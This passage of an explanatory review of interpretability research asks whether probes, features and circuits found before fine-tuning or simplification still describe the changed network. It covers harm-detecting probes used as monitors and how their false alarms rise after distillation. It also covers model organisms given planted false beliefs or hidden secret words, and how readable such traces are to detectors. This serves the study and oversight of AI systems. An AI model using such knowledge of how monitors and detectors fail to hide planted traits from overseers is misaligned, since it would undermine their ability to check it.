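Probe scores from before fine-tuning may also help predict how well a network will do afterwards. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) predicted the fine-tuned performance of 25 networks from three probe scores each. Their errors were roughly 40 to 80% smaller than when they used random numbers. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best three of 84 scores, a large number to choose from with only 25 networks. They had also deliberately damaged 20 of the networks by training them on scrambled text, which is likely to lower both the probe scores and the later performance.

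### Strengthening a mechanism that already exists

Studies of circuits show more directly what fine-tuning changes. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, keeps track of objects. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q ..."), and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that passes along the *position* of the right box in the list, then uses it to fetch the object.

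They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the network, mean-ablating all the other heads. Two of the versions, Goat and FLoat, were trained on the same arithmetic problems. Of these two, only Goat used LoRA, a method that restricts the weight changes to a compact form.

| Network | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, Llama's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
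| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero, so the original circuit clearly survived. In the arithmetic models it also works better than it did in Llama. The title's claim that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms is only part of the explanation, though. Of Goat's 16-point gain, the original circuit alone accounts for 7. When Prakash and colleagues searched for a circuit in each arithmetic model from scratch, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning strengthened the old circuit and seems to have recruited more heads into it. (The exact shares may depend on the choice of mean ablation, as circuit scores often do.)

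Prakash and colleagues also improved Llama's performance by patching activations from the fine-tuned models into its matching parts. Llama's later layers could use these activations even though they had never trained on activations from another network. Llama and the fine-tuned models must therefore represent positions in a similar way, which helps explain why an old probe might keep working after fine-tuning.

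### Wrapping a mechanism

Fine-tuning can also change a network's behaviour while leaving an earlier ability almost intact. Jain, Kirk and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small transformation that fine-tuning adds (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023). In one experiment, they compiled a transformer that counts one letter in a string, then fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount.

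Suppose the network already counts a's and is fine-tuned to count b's, using strings that all have two more b's than a's. It can appear to have learned the new skill when it is only counting a's and adding 2. It would correctly answer 5 for a string with three a's and five b's, but it would also answer 5 for a string with three a's and four b's, where the correct answer is 4.

Jain and colleagues say that a network has the capability to compute f on some set of inputs if, for each of those inputs, a linear readout at some layer gives the value of f. By this definition, a network can keep a capability that no longer shows in its output. In their small networks, a linear probe could still recover the original answers after fine-tuning, and removing a few weights or neurons often restored the original behaviour.

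Like a probe, the readout in this definition may find information that the network no longer uses. Retraining provides stronger evidence. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the networks again on some of the original data, and the old ability returned after only a few updates. If a network without the ability needs many more updates to learn it, this quick return suggests that the mechanism was still there. The same test could have helped with the losses in BERT, where a linear probe could not distinguish missing information from information in a form the probe could not read.

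Probing only the last layer can exaggerate the loss from fine-tuning. After BERT was trained on all the question pairs, its score for swapped words fell to 54% in the last layer but was still 63% in layer 7, compared with 76% originally.

Jain and colleagues worked mainly with compiled networks and artificial grammars, plus a language model trained on simple children's stories. Researchers know exactly which abilities such networks had before fine-tuning. Nobody can list the original abilities of a large chat model, so it is harder to say how often wrappers explain its behaviour.

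### Using an old probe on a new model

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), an October preprint, applies both the old-probe and new-probe tests to larger language models. Tsatsos trained linear probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, which had learned only to predict text, and then applied each probe unchanged to two models that developers had trained from the same base. These were a chat model and a distilled reasoning model, which was fine-tuned on 800,000 examples produced with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

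The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 requests in which the safe ones use the same alarming words as the unsafe ones. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe because it is about computers. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Base model | Base probe on base model | Old probe on distilled model | New probe on distilled model | Old probe on chat model | New probe on chat model |
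|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes worked about as well on the successors as on the original networks. New probes did slightly better in all eight cases, so the successors' activations separate the two kinds of prompt a little more clearly, partly along directions the old probes don't use. For the distilled Llama model, the old probe alone would suggest that separation got slightly worse, and the new probe alone that it got slightly better. Both differences are small, and the study used only 450 prompts.

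Tsatsos also measured how far fine-tuning had turned the direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one. The angle was 17° to 35°, which sounds like enough to damage an old probe. If the two classes formed equal round clouds, and the turn were the only reason for the loss, the old probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation available to a new probe. AUC converts to separation by

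AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where d′ is the distance between the two classes' average scores, in standard deviations, and Φ is the normal distribution function. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the new probe's AUC of 0.881 gives d′ = 1.67 and the old probe's 0.875 gives 1.63. The old probe therefore keeps about 98% of the separation, although the angle of 34.9° predicts only 82%. In the four distilled models, old probes kept 88 to 98%.

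A probe trained before fine-tuning can still work after the direction separating two classes has turned, because the probe measures only one direction. Suppose fine-tuning changes the difference between the class averages from (2, 0) to (2, 1.4). The difference has turned by 35°, but a probe that measures only the first coordinate still finds a difference of 2. Measuring how far a direction has turned is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

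Tsatsos then checked whether the turn was specific to harmfulness. He built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation turned them by similar amounts. This suggests that distillation changes activations broadly, not only those related to harmfulness. The check varies the property and keeps the fine-tuning the same, so it complements a control network trained on an unrelated task.

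### What a stable AUC can hide

AUC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, but a monitor also needs a threshold for flagging them. At their default threshold, the base probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of a separate set of harmless requests that sound harmful, and 38 to 68% when applied to the distilled models. A company that checked only the AUC would have missed the extra false alarms.

A constant shift in the activations could cause this. If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation, a probe's score changes from w·x + b to w·x + b + w·δ. Every prompt's score moves by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, but more prompts may cross the threshold. Tsatsos does not test this explanation, but recalibrating the threshold on the fine-tuned model would correct such a shift.

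The probes may also detect something other than harm. On XSTest, they beat the best classifier that used only the text by 0.15 to 0.20, but on the separate prompts the advantage was as small as 0.03 for one model. The false alarms suggest that the probes partly detect whether a request sounds dangerous. Successful transfer therefore means that the successor represents whatever the old probe detected, which may not be harm.

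### Features and steering vectors

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few learned features, transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned version in many cases but not all. Tsatsos cites a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues, who replaced a chat model's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on its base model. In Mistral-7B, this preserved 98.85% of the model's text-prediction performance, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model. In an early Gemma model, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

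A feature may change meaning after fine-tuning even if the reconstruction is good. In a 2026 study, Galichin and colleagues found that features from base models remained relevant in chat models but activated in different patterns. A researcher who labelled a feature by the inputs that activate it in the base model would need to check the label again after fine-tuning.

A probe only requires that the information remain in the activations, but a steering vector also requires that the later layers respond to it as before. Fine-tuning could leave a direction readable while changing how those layers respond to it. The patches between Llama and its arithmetic versions are encouraging because the receiving network responded usefully, but they tested only one task. According to Tsatsos, a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues found that some fine-tuning methods produce a distinct refusal mechanism.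 A steering vector for refusal might well fail on a model fine-tuned that way.

### Planting a trait

To test a detection method, researchers need networks with a known trait. One way to get them is to fine-tune a network to have that trait, such as a false belief or a secret it must keep. They call the result a model organism. A successful test shows that the method can detect the planted trait, but people usually want to know whether it would detect a similar trait that arose in ordinary training.

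A probe fitted before fine-tuning is useful because it cannot adapt to the planted trait. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits truth probes to an unmodified model using 1,600 statements, freezes them, and applies them to versions of the model with planted beliefs. If a frozen probe scores a planted falsehood as true, the fine-tuned network may represent that falsehood in the same way as facts learned before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning might instead have raised the score of every statement, so the probe also needs testing on true and false statements unrelated to the planted belief.

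*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines models fine-tuned for the game Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a word without revealing it. A probe must identify the hidden word from five options. The researchers trained probes under one combination of training method and recording condition and tested them under the others. The hidden word remained broadly readable, so an accidental feature of one kind of prompt is unlikely to explain the result. The test does not show how fine-tuning made the word so easy to read.

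### The traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Planted traits may be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had trained on synthetic documents that presented false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes. Six had trained on harmful advice, six on Taboo, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

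Their method compares the original and fine-tuned networks on ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the trait:

1. Run both networks on 10,000 samples of text and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original network's activation from the fine-tuned network's, and average the result over all samples at each position. This gives an average difference δ.
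3. Insert δ into a prompt that makes the network repeat words, and see which words it predicts.
4. Add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned network's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read the answers.

Between 20 and 80% of the top 20 words in step 3 were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of trait and the model. For the network trained on lists of numbers, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In step 4, the answers resembled the fine-tuning data. The same network began to write about "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

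Minder and colleagues then had AI agents guess the purpose of each network's fine-tuning. Some agents received the results of steps 3 and 4, and others could only talk to the networks. A separate model graded the guesses from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic, while 4 or more required specific details.

| Agent's information | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more (% of networks) | Grade of 4 or more (% of networks) |
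|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

An agent that sent no prompts did much better than one that could send 50. Agents were also about as good at identifying false facts when the team subtracted the activations of the *base* model from those of the fine-tuned chat model. This comparison was harder because the difference also included the effects of all the chat training.

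### Why the traces make detection look easy

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a network can improve its predictions by adding a constant signal for baking to its activations, and the signal then appears on unrelated text too. They tested this with subspace patching, which replaces the fine-tuned network's value along δ with the original network's.

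This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested, so the signal helped there. On ordinary text, it improved the predictions of a Qwen model and a Llama model, as expected if the signal were a form of overfitting. It made a Gemma model's predictions slightly worse, but replacing other directions did similar harm. Minder and colleagues think that fine-tuning had changed the Gemma model's activations so much that values from the original model no longer fitted.

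A constant signal can make a probe's accuracy on model organisms misleading. Minder and colleagues examined Taboo models, in which each hidden word had its own fine-tuned network. A probe that compares such networks can identify the word from the constant signal alone, even on text unrelated to the game. Its high accuracy would not show that the network retrieves the hidden word when it gives a hint.

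Detection on ordinary chat models may be much harder. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace after broad chat training, and weaker traces after fine-tuning on a moderately narrow field. A method that finds planted traits this way might therefore miss one that a chat model acquired from varied data. Chat training does still change activations. In the chat models that Tsatsos tested, the direction for harmful requests had turned by 17° to 34°. This direction is the difference between two class averages, so adding the same vector to every activation cannot turn it, because the vector cancels in the subtraction. Chat training must therefore change activations in a way that depends on the input, and an average over unrelated text can miss such changes.

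### Making planted traits more realistic

Minder and colleagues tried several ways to weaken the trace. Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data worked best. They did this so that a constant signal for one topic would no longer help on every document. They kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary text. Even 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

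In the Llama model, adding a small amount of ordinary text removed the trace almost completely but also weakened the network's belief in the false facts. An agent may therefore fail on such a network because there is less to find. The trade-off was much milder in the Qwen and Gemma models, so weaker beliefs probably do not explain most of the reduction in the trace there. Training on fewer documents also reduced both the trace and the belief. Ablating chosen concepts during fine-tuning had only a limited effect on the trace.

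Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible while making sure the network still acquires the trait. They caution that narrow fine-tuning may leave other artefacts that their method does not reveal.

A matched control could catch some misleading probe results. For a network trained on false documents about baking, the control would be a copy of the original network trained for the same number of steps on *true* documents about baking, in the same style. Both networks would probably carry a constant signal for baking, but only the first would have the false belief. If a probe gives both the same score, it has detected the subject of the documents and cannot test for false beliefs.

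## Can a network be retrained for easier measurement and still stand for the original?

Researchers also fine-tune transformers to work without parts that make their calculations hard to break down. They then study the simpler network and hope that the findings apply to the original.

Researchers usually cite similar loss as evidence that the two versions are alike. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. But two networks with the same loss can do well on different texts, and even two with identical outputs may run different algorithms, as the two ways of computing XOR show. A researcher who wants to explain the original therefore needs evidence about its mechanism as well as its loss and behaviour.

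### Taking out LayerNorm

A transformer applies LayerNorm whenever an attention or MLP layer reads from the residual stream, and once more before the final matrix. For a vector x,

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the mean of the numbers in x and σ is their standard deviation. Training sets γ and β, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Leaving γ and β aside, (2, 6) has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so it becomes (−1, 1). The much longer vector (10, 30) also becomes (−1, 1).

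LayerNorm helps keep training stable, but it complicates interpretability. Because σ depends on everything in the residual stream, each component can change how every other component's output affects later layers.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ with a constant. This is a reasonable approximation for most tokens, since σ varies little except at the first token and at end-of-text markers. But replacing σ everywhere at once irreparably damaged GPT-2 small, so Heimersheim had to replace it in a few places at a time and fine-tune in between.

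Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2. They treated GPT-2 small as follows:

1. Fine-tune the network normally for 20 steps.
2. Fix σ at its current average in the LayerNorm before the first MLP layer. Do the same for the next MLP layer every two steps.
3. Repeat this for the attention layers, first for the inputs that determine where each head attends, then for the inputs that determine what it copies.
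4. Fix σ in the final LayerNorm at step 104, and continue fine-tuning until step 300.

With 12 layers, this makes 37 replacements. Baroni and colleagues also penalized differences in σ between positions, which helped keep the larger networks stable.

If the constant is 2, the vector (10, 30) becomes (−5, 5) instead of (−1, 1). The length of a vector now affects the layers that take it as input, and the network has to adapt to that.

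### The cost in loss

Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned a control copy of each network for the same number of steps without removing anything. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText, which they used for fine-tuning, and on a filtered version of The Pile, a broader collection of text.

| Network | OpenWebText | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Small, original | 3.101 | 2.790 |
| Small, control | 3.013 | 2.811 |
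| Small, without LayerNorm | 3.080 | 2.876 |
| XL, original | 2.557 | 2.374 |
| XL, control | 2.480 | 2.382 |
| XL, without LayerNorm | 2.505 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, both networks without LayerNorm did better than their originals, but the controls did better still. The improvement therefore came from further training on that kind of text, and removing LayerNorm reduced that improvement. On the filtered Pile, the XL network's loss is 0.025 above the original's, so it gives the right token about 2.5% less probability on a typical prediction. For the small network, the reduction is about 8%.

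Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the controls, so Baroni and colleagues infer that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit. Heimersheim's best version did worse by about 0.05, and he estimates that shrinking GPT-2 small from 117 million weights to 93 million would have the same effect.

### Three texts out of ten thousand

On the unfiltered Pile, the XL network without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130.2, against 2.44 for the original, but the median losses were similar, at 1.09 and 1.01. Baroni and colleagues traced the high average to three of the 10,000 samples. These contained combinations of characters such as tabs and form feeds that were absent from the fine-tuning text, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million.

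The original network's final LayerNorm fixes the scale of the vector that reaches the last matrix, which limits how large the logits can get. In the altered network, a vector that grows out of control reaches that matrix without being rescaled and can produce enormous logits.

The two networks behave similarly on ordinary prose. But on computer code or deliberately strange inputs, findings from the altered network may not apply to the original, and a loss measured on filtered text would not show the problem.

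### An exact measurement of a different network

The main attraction of removing LayerNorm is a more accurate form of direct logit attribution. This technique estimates how much a component's output c adds directly to a token's logit. To get the true direct effect, the researcher subtracts c from the final residual stream r and recalculates:

direct effect = LN(r) · u − LN(r − c) · u

Here u is the token's column in the final matrix. Direct logit attribution skips the recalculation and treats σ as if it would stay the same without c. In the earlier example of rescaling, removing a head that contributed 0.5 lowered the logit by only 0.27. Direct logit attribution gives 0.5 for that head, and the recalculation gives 0.27. (The rescaling counted as self-repair there, whereas Baroni and colleagues include it in the direct effect.)

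They compared the two calculations for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. The average error, as a share of the average direct effect, was 49% in the original, 58% in the control and 0% in the network without LayerNorm. The first two figures have wide, overlapping confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning alone increased the error.

The 0% follows from algebra. Removing c cannot change σ once σ is a constant, so the two calculations are the same. The estimate is therefore exact for the altered network, but this is not evidence that any head has the same direct effect in the original. Testing that would require comparing each head's direct effect across the networks.

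A researcher who wants the direct effect of one head in the original can also do the recalculation, which takes little compute. In the altered network, however, the components' contributions add up. In the original, the direct effects of two heads need not sum to the effect of removing both, because removing each one changes the scale for the other. Additive contributions are much easier to assemble into a circuit, so the altered network is still useful if its heads do roughly the same things as the original's.

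### Signs of a shared mechanism

Some evidence suggests that a retrained network can still stand for the original. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching, which approximates activation patching without inserting each activation and running the network again. It multiplies the slope of the output with respect to the activation by the difference between the activation's two values. If a network outputs a², moving a from 1 to 3 changes the output by 8. The shortcut predicts a change of 4, because the slope at 1 is 2 and a increases by 2.

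Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of this kind of error. Baroni and colleagues tested this by patching the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small, using 480 prompts for the task with two names. Removing LayerNorm did not make the shortcut more accurate, so the error must come largely from other non-linear parts of the network. They used the retrained network to study LayerNorm itself, which requires much less similarity to the original network than using it to explain the original would.

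Attribution patching also gave very similar results for the original, the control and the network without LayerNorm. This suggests that information about the names passes through the same positions at about the same layers in all three. The comparison is coarse, though, because the residual stream combines the output of many components, so different heads could move the same information between the same positions in each network.

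### Neurons that lost their function

Other comparisons showed clear differences. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the activation at the first token grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, becoming far longer than the activations at other positions. In the version without LayerNorm, its length stays between about 300 and 500. The penalty on differences in σ discourages the large increase, but the increase was also absent in runs without the penalty.

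Many heads in GPT-2 also give much of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. The share of heads that gave it at least 30% fell from 55.3% in the original network to 45.3% in the altered one. A study of the altered network would therefore somewhat underestimate how common attention sinks are in the original.

For a few neurons in the last MLP layer, the result would be entirely wrong. Earlier work had identified these as confidence neurons, which control the confidence of the network's predictions. Each one adds a long vector in a direction that the final matrix maps almost to zero, so it hardly changes any logit directly. But the vector increases σ, which makes the final LayerNorm shrink all the logits together. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first is about 7.4 times as probable as the second. Increasing σ by 25% reduces the logits to 3.2 and 1.6,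 and the ratio falls to about 5.

Baroni and colleagues searched the weights of the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the network without LayerNorm for neurons of this type, and the same three ranked highest in each. Mean-ablating all three in the original lowered the entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, by more than 3% and changed the loss by only about 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the control and not measurable in the network without LayerNorm, because a change in σ no longer reaches the logits there.

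A researcher who compared only the weights would conclude that these neurons had survived the retraining, and one who ablated them only in the altered network would conclude that they do nothing, which is false of the original. The altered network is also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper gives 0.019 as 0.0019, but the confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) Losing the confidence neurons probably explains only part of this overconfidence. Ablating the corresponding neurons in the GPT-2 small control lowered its entropy to that of the altered network, but a difference in loss remained.

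Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". This is fair if they mean that a network can learn to predict text almost as well without LayerNorm. But the original network uses LayerNorm to adjust its confidence, and removing it without retraining breaks the network. Heimersheim is more careful, saying that nobody knows whether findings from the altered network would transfer to the original, though he is somewhat encouraged that other techniques have transferred between models.

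### Closing most of the attention links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, simplify a different part of the transformer. An ordinary attention head gives every available position at least a little attention, so information can travel along a very large number of links. They add a gate to each link. The gate between positions i and j is open with probability

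1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = qᵢ · kⱼ

The vectors qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key that the head already uses to compute how much attention position i gives to position j. The gate lets nothing through when it is closed. A score of 3 opens it about 95% of the time, and a score of −3 about 5%.

Fine-tuning then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a target. Training puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is below the target, and more on prediction when it is above. Draye and colleagues also trained the network to match the original's predicted probabilities, which constrains its behaviour more tightly than the loss alone.

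| Network | Loss before | Target loss | Attention links still open (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44 |

Both networks ended within 0.01 of their targets, and the sparse OLMo largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks. A head in the sparse GPT-2 averages far less than one open link per token, so it copies nothing at most positions.

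The targets come from the original networks rather than from copies fine-tuned for the same time with all links open. For GPT-2, this may understate how much closing links hurts performance. Draye and colleagues fine-tuned it on OpenWebText, and in the LayerNorm experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on that text lowered the loss of GPT-2 small by 0.09. A copy fine-tuned with all links open might therefore have reached a loss well below 3.48. The problem is smaller for OLMo, which they fine-tuned on the dataset its developers had trained it on.

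### Whose circuits are they?

The circuits in the sparse networks are smaller. Draye and colleagues ranked attention heads by the effect of patching each one, then counted how many they had to keep to retain 90% of the logit difference. To copy a letter from an earlier sequence, a sparse network needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for its original. Across the other tasks, including the one with two names, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

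Some of the reduction in links is automatic, since a closed link cannot belong to a circuit. The reduction in heads is more informative, because the training did not directly limit how many heads could take part. For each network, Draye and colleagues reported the smaller of the two circuits found with zero and mean ablation. Circuit scores vary with the type of ablation, so the exact ratios may too.

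Draye and colleagues describe sparsity both as revealing the minimal backbone behind a model's behaviour and as letting the model reorganise its connections. If fine-tuning only removed 52 heads that added little to the copying task, the remaining 9 might be the core of the original circuit. But if it moved the work of many heads into a few, those 9 now do something that none of them did before.

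Their own small demonstration is an example of reorganisation. They trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on attention links to make it sparse. Both gave the right sums, but the ordinary network spread information about the digits over all positions, while the sparse one attended first to the two digits it had to add and then to the carry, if there was one. A description of the sparse network would therefore predict the ordinary network's outputs but misrepresent how information flows through it.

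These two networks were trained separately, whereas the sparse GPT-2 started from the original's weights and may have kept more of its structure. To check this, a researcher could keep the same 9 heads in the original, ablate all the others, and measure how much of the logit difference remains. If the heads do well compared with random sets of 9, the ranking method missed a small circuit in the original. If they do badly, the small circuit is largely a product of the retraining. Prakash and colleagues ran the same kind of test in the other direction, looking for Llama's circuit in its fine-tuned successors. Draye and colleagues compare only the sizes of the circuits, which doesn't show which heads belong to them.

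Sparsity also helped when Draye and colleagues traced how learned features influence one another. For a typical connection between two features, 90% of the influence came from 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse GPT-2 than in the original. Given the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Draye and colleagues note that their account of this prompt agrees with a published analysis of another model. This is some evidence, though from only one prompt, that the explanation is not specific to the sparse network.

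### Sparse networks trained from scratch

A team at OpenAI trained the networks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* from scratch on Python code, so these networks have no original. After each training step, the team set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A finding about such a network could still hold for ordinary, dense networks as a class if both kinds tend to learn the same algorithms.

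The team pruned sparse and dense networks with similar losses down to the smallest circuits that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks. The sparse networks' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense networks' circuits. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, uses only two neurons and one attention head. The first neuron detects an opening quotation mark and the second records whether it is single or double. The head then copies the type from the opening mark to the end of the string.

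The team also used another circuit to predict a mistake. This circuit helps the network decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. An attention head estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. With two open brackets among 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, but with two among 40 it is only 0.05. The network should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

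This failure on long lists is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a similar loss is, because the team predicted it from the circuit before looking for it. The evidence would be stronger if the failure were more specific, since a dense network might handle long lists badly for other reasons, such as attending too weakly to distant brackets. The team also found that sparse and dense networks tend to do well and badly on the same tokens. The correlation was about as high as between two dense networks with different random starting points, but much of it may exist only because some tokens are harder for any network to predict.

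The circuits do not yet fully explain even the sparse networks. The team accepts that a stricter test, causal scrubbing, would give more confidence than mean ablation. In that test, a researcher should be able to replace any supposedly irrelevant activation with a value from a random text, and to swap any two values that the explanation treats as equivalent. In early experiments, the first requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation, and the second held for only some tasks.

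### Bridges to a dense network

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, so the team does not expect them to replace frontier models. It tried instead to tie a sparse network to a particular dense one. A *bridge* converts the dense network's activations into the sparse network's and back again, with one bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer. The team trained the bridges and the sparse network together, with three goals besides ordinary text prediction:

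- Each bridge should convert activations accurately in both directions.
- When the dense network runs the first layers and the sparse network finishes, the prediction should match the dense network's.
- The same should hold when the sparse network starts and the dense network finishes.

A sparse network trained this way has to exchange information with a specific dense network at every layer, which is a much stricter requirement than reaching the same loss.

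The team ran two small steering tests with a four-layer dense network. In the first, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The team calculated the change that would switch the sparse network's quotation-mark channel to "single", then used the bridge to apply a matching change to the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second test, a similar change made the dense network more likely to put a colon after "return True", as it would after "while True", but the effect was weaker.

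These results show that a change designed in the sparse network can influence the dense network in the expected direction. The team calls the results preliminary, and they cover only two channels, which the team chose by hand. As with any successful intervention, the change could also be working through a mechanism that the original network does not use.

Bridges also compare the networks only at the points between layers. Suppose the sparse network identifies the quotation mark with two neurons and the dense network uses two hundred. A bridge can still match them perfectly if both layers pass on equivalent information. The sparse network would then be a poor guide to how each dense layer computes its output, even though it would be a good guide to what the layer contributes.

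### Removing inputs and retraining

A researcher can also retrain a network to find out which parts of its input matter. Suppose an explanation method marks certain pixels in a set of photographs as the most important, and an image classifier makes more mistakes when the researcher greys them out. The classifier may have needed those pixels, or the grey patches may have caused the mistakes because its training data had none. Retraining the classifier on the greyed-out photographs removes the second possibility.

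But retraining also lets the classifier find a substitute for what was removed. For example, suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the two inputs are always equal and the weights are (1, 0), so it relies entirely on x₁. If a researcher sets x₁ to zero and retrains, the weights can become (0, 1) and performance recovers fully. This recovery shows that the data contain the same information elsewhere, not that the original network didn't use x₁. For a similar reason, Li and Janson rejected retraining as a measure of a component's importance.

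A fall in performance that remains after retraining is more informative. If the retrained network performs as well as any network could with the remaining inputs, and the original did better, the original must have used information in the removed inputs. This argument fails if the retraining was too short or started from poor initial weights, so researchers should repeat it and check that longer training does not help. The lasting gap in loss after LayerNorm is removed similarly suggests that the original network gets some benefit from it.

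Alternatively, a researcher can prepare a network for the test by hiding random parts of the input throughout training, so that the network learns to handle missing pieces. The researcher then explains this network and masks its inputs without changing its weights again. The explanation and the test therefore concern the same network, and the masked inputs resemble those it was trained on.

However, a network trained with random masking may differ from one trained normally. Random masking penalises reliance on any single input, so in the small example it would push the network to use both x₁ and x₂, whereas the ordinary network used only x₁. This difference is not a problem if a company deploys the network trained with masking, because that is the network people want to understand. But using it to explain an ordinary classifier raises the same doubts as using any other retrained substitute.

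### Tests for a substitute

How closely a retrained network must match the original depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to show that a network *can* do a task with few attention links only needs to train one that does. But if the retrained network is a substitute for the original, the researcher must compare the two directly and include a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning without the simplification. Without that control, the effects of fine-tuning could mask harm caused by the simplification, or be mistaken for the cause of that harm.

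Behaviour is the easier part to check. The researcher can run both networks on the same texts and compare their probabilities for each token, looking at the largest differences as well as the average. The texts should include unusual ones, since three samples were enough to expose the problem in GPT-2 XL. If the differences are large, the substitute cannot stand for the original on that kind of input. Even if they are small, the two networks may use different mechanisms.

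The most direct test of whether the two networks share a mechanism is to check a finding from the retrained network in the original. If a few heads carry out a task in the sparse version, keeping only those heads in the original should preserve most of its performance, and ablating them along with any backups should harm it. Doing the same with random sets of heads of the same size should have neither effect. The ablation of the confidence neurons was a test of this kind, and it found a function in the original that the altered network had lost. Exchanging activations between the networks also helps, because it shows whether the later layers of one can use the output of the other's earlier layers.

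Simplifying a network can be useful even if researchers must check every finding in the original, because checking a specific proposal is much easier than finding one. Even GPT-2 small has far too many combinations of heads to search. Researchers can use a simpler network to pick nine heads to try, and testing those nine in the original takes only a few runs on each prompt.

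## Do a model's reports about itself count after it has been steered or fine-tuned?

A researcher can ask a language model about itself, instead of reading its activations, and treat the answer as a measurement. Examples of these self-reports are "I'm 80% sure" and "I notice something unusual". The network that produces a self-report also contains the state being reported, whereas a probe is separate from the network. Steering or fine-tuning can therefore change the state, the way the network reports it, or both.

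### Injecting a concept

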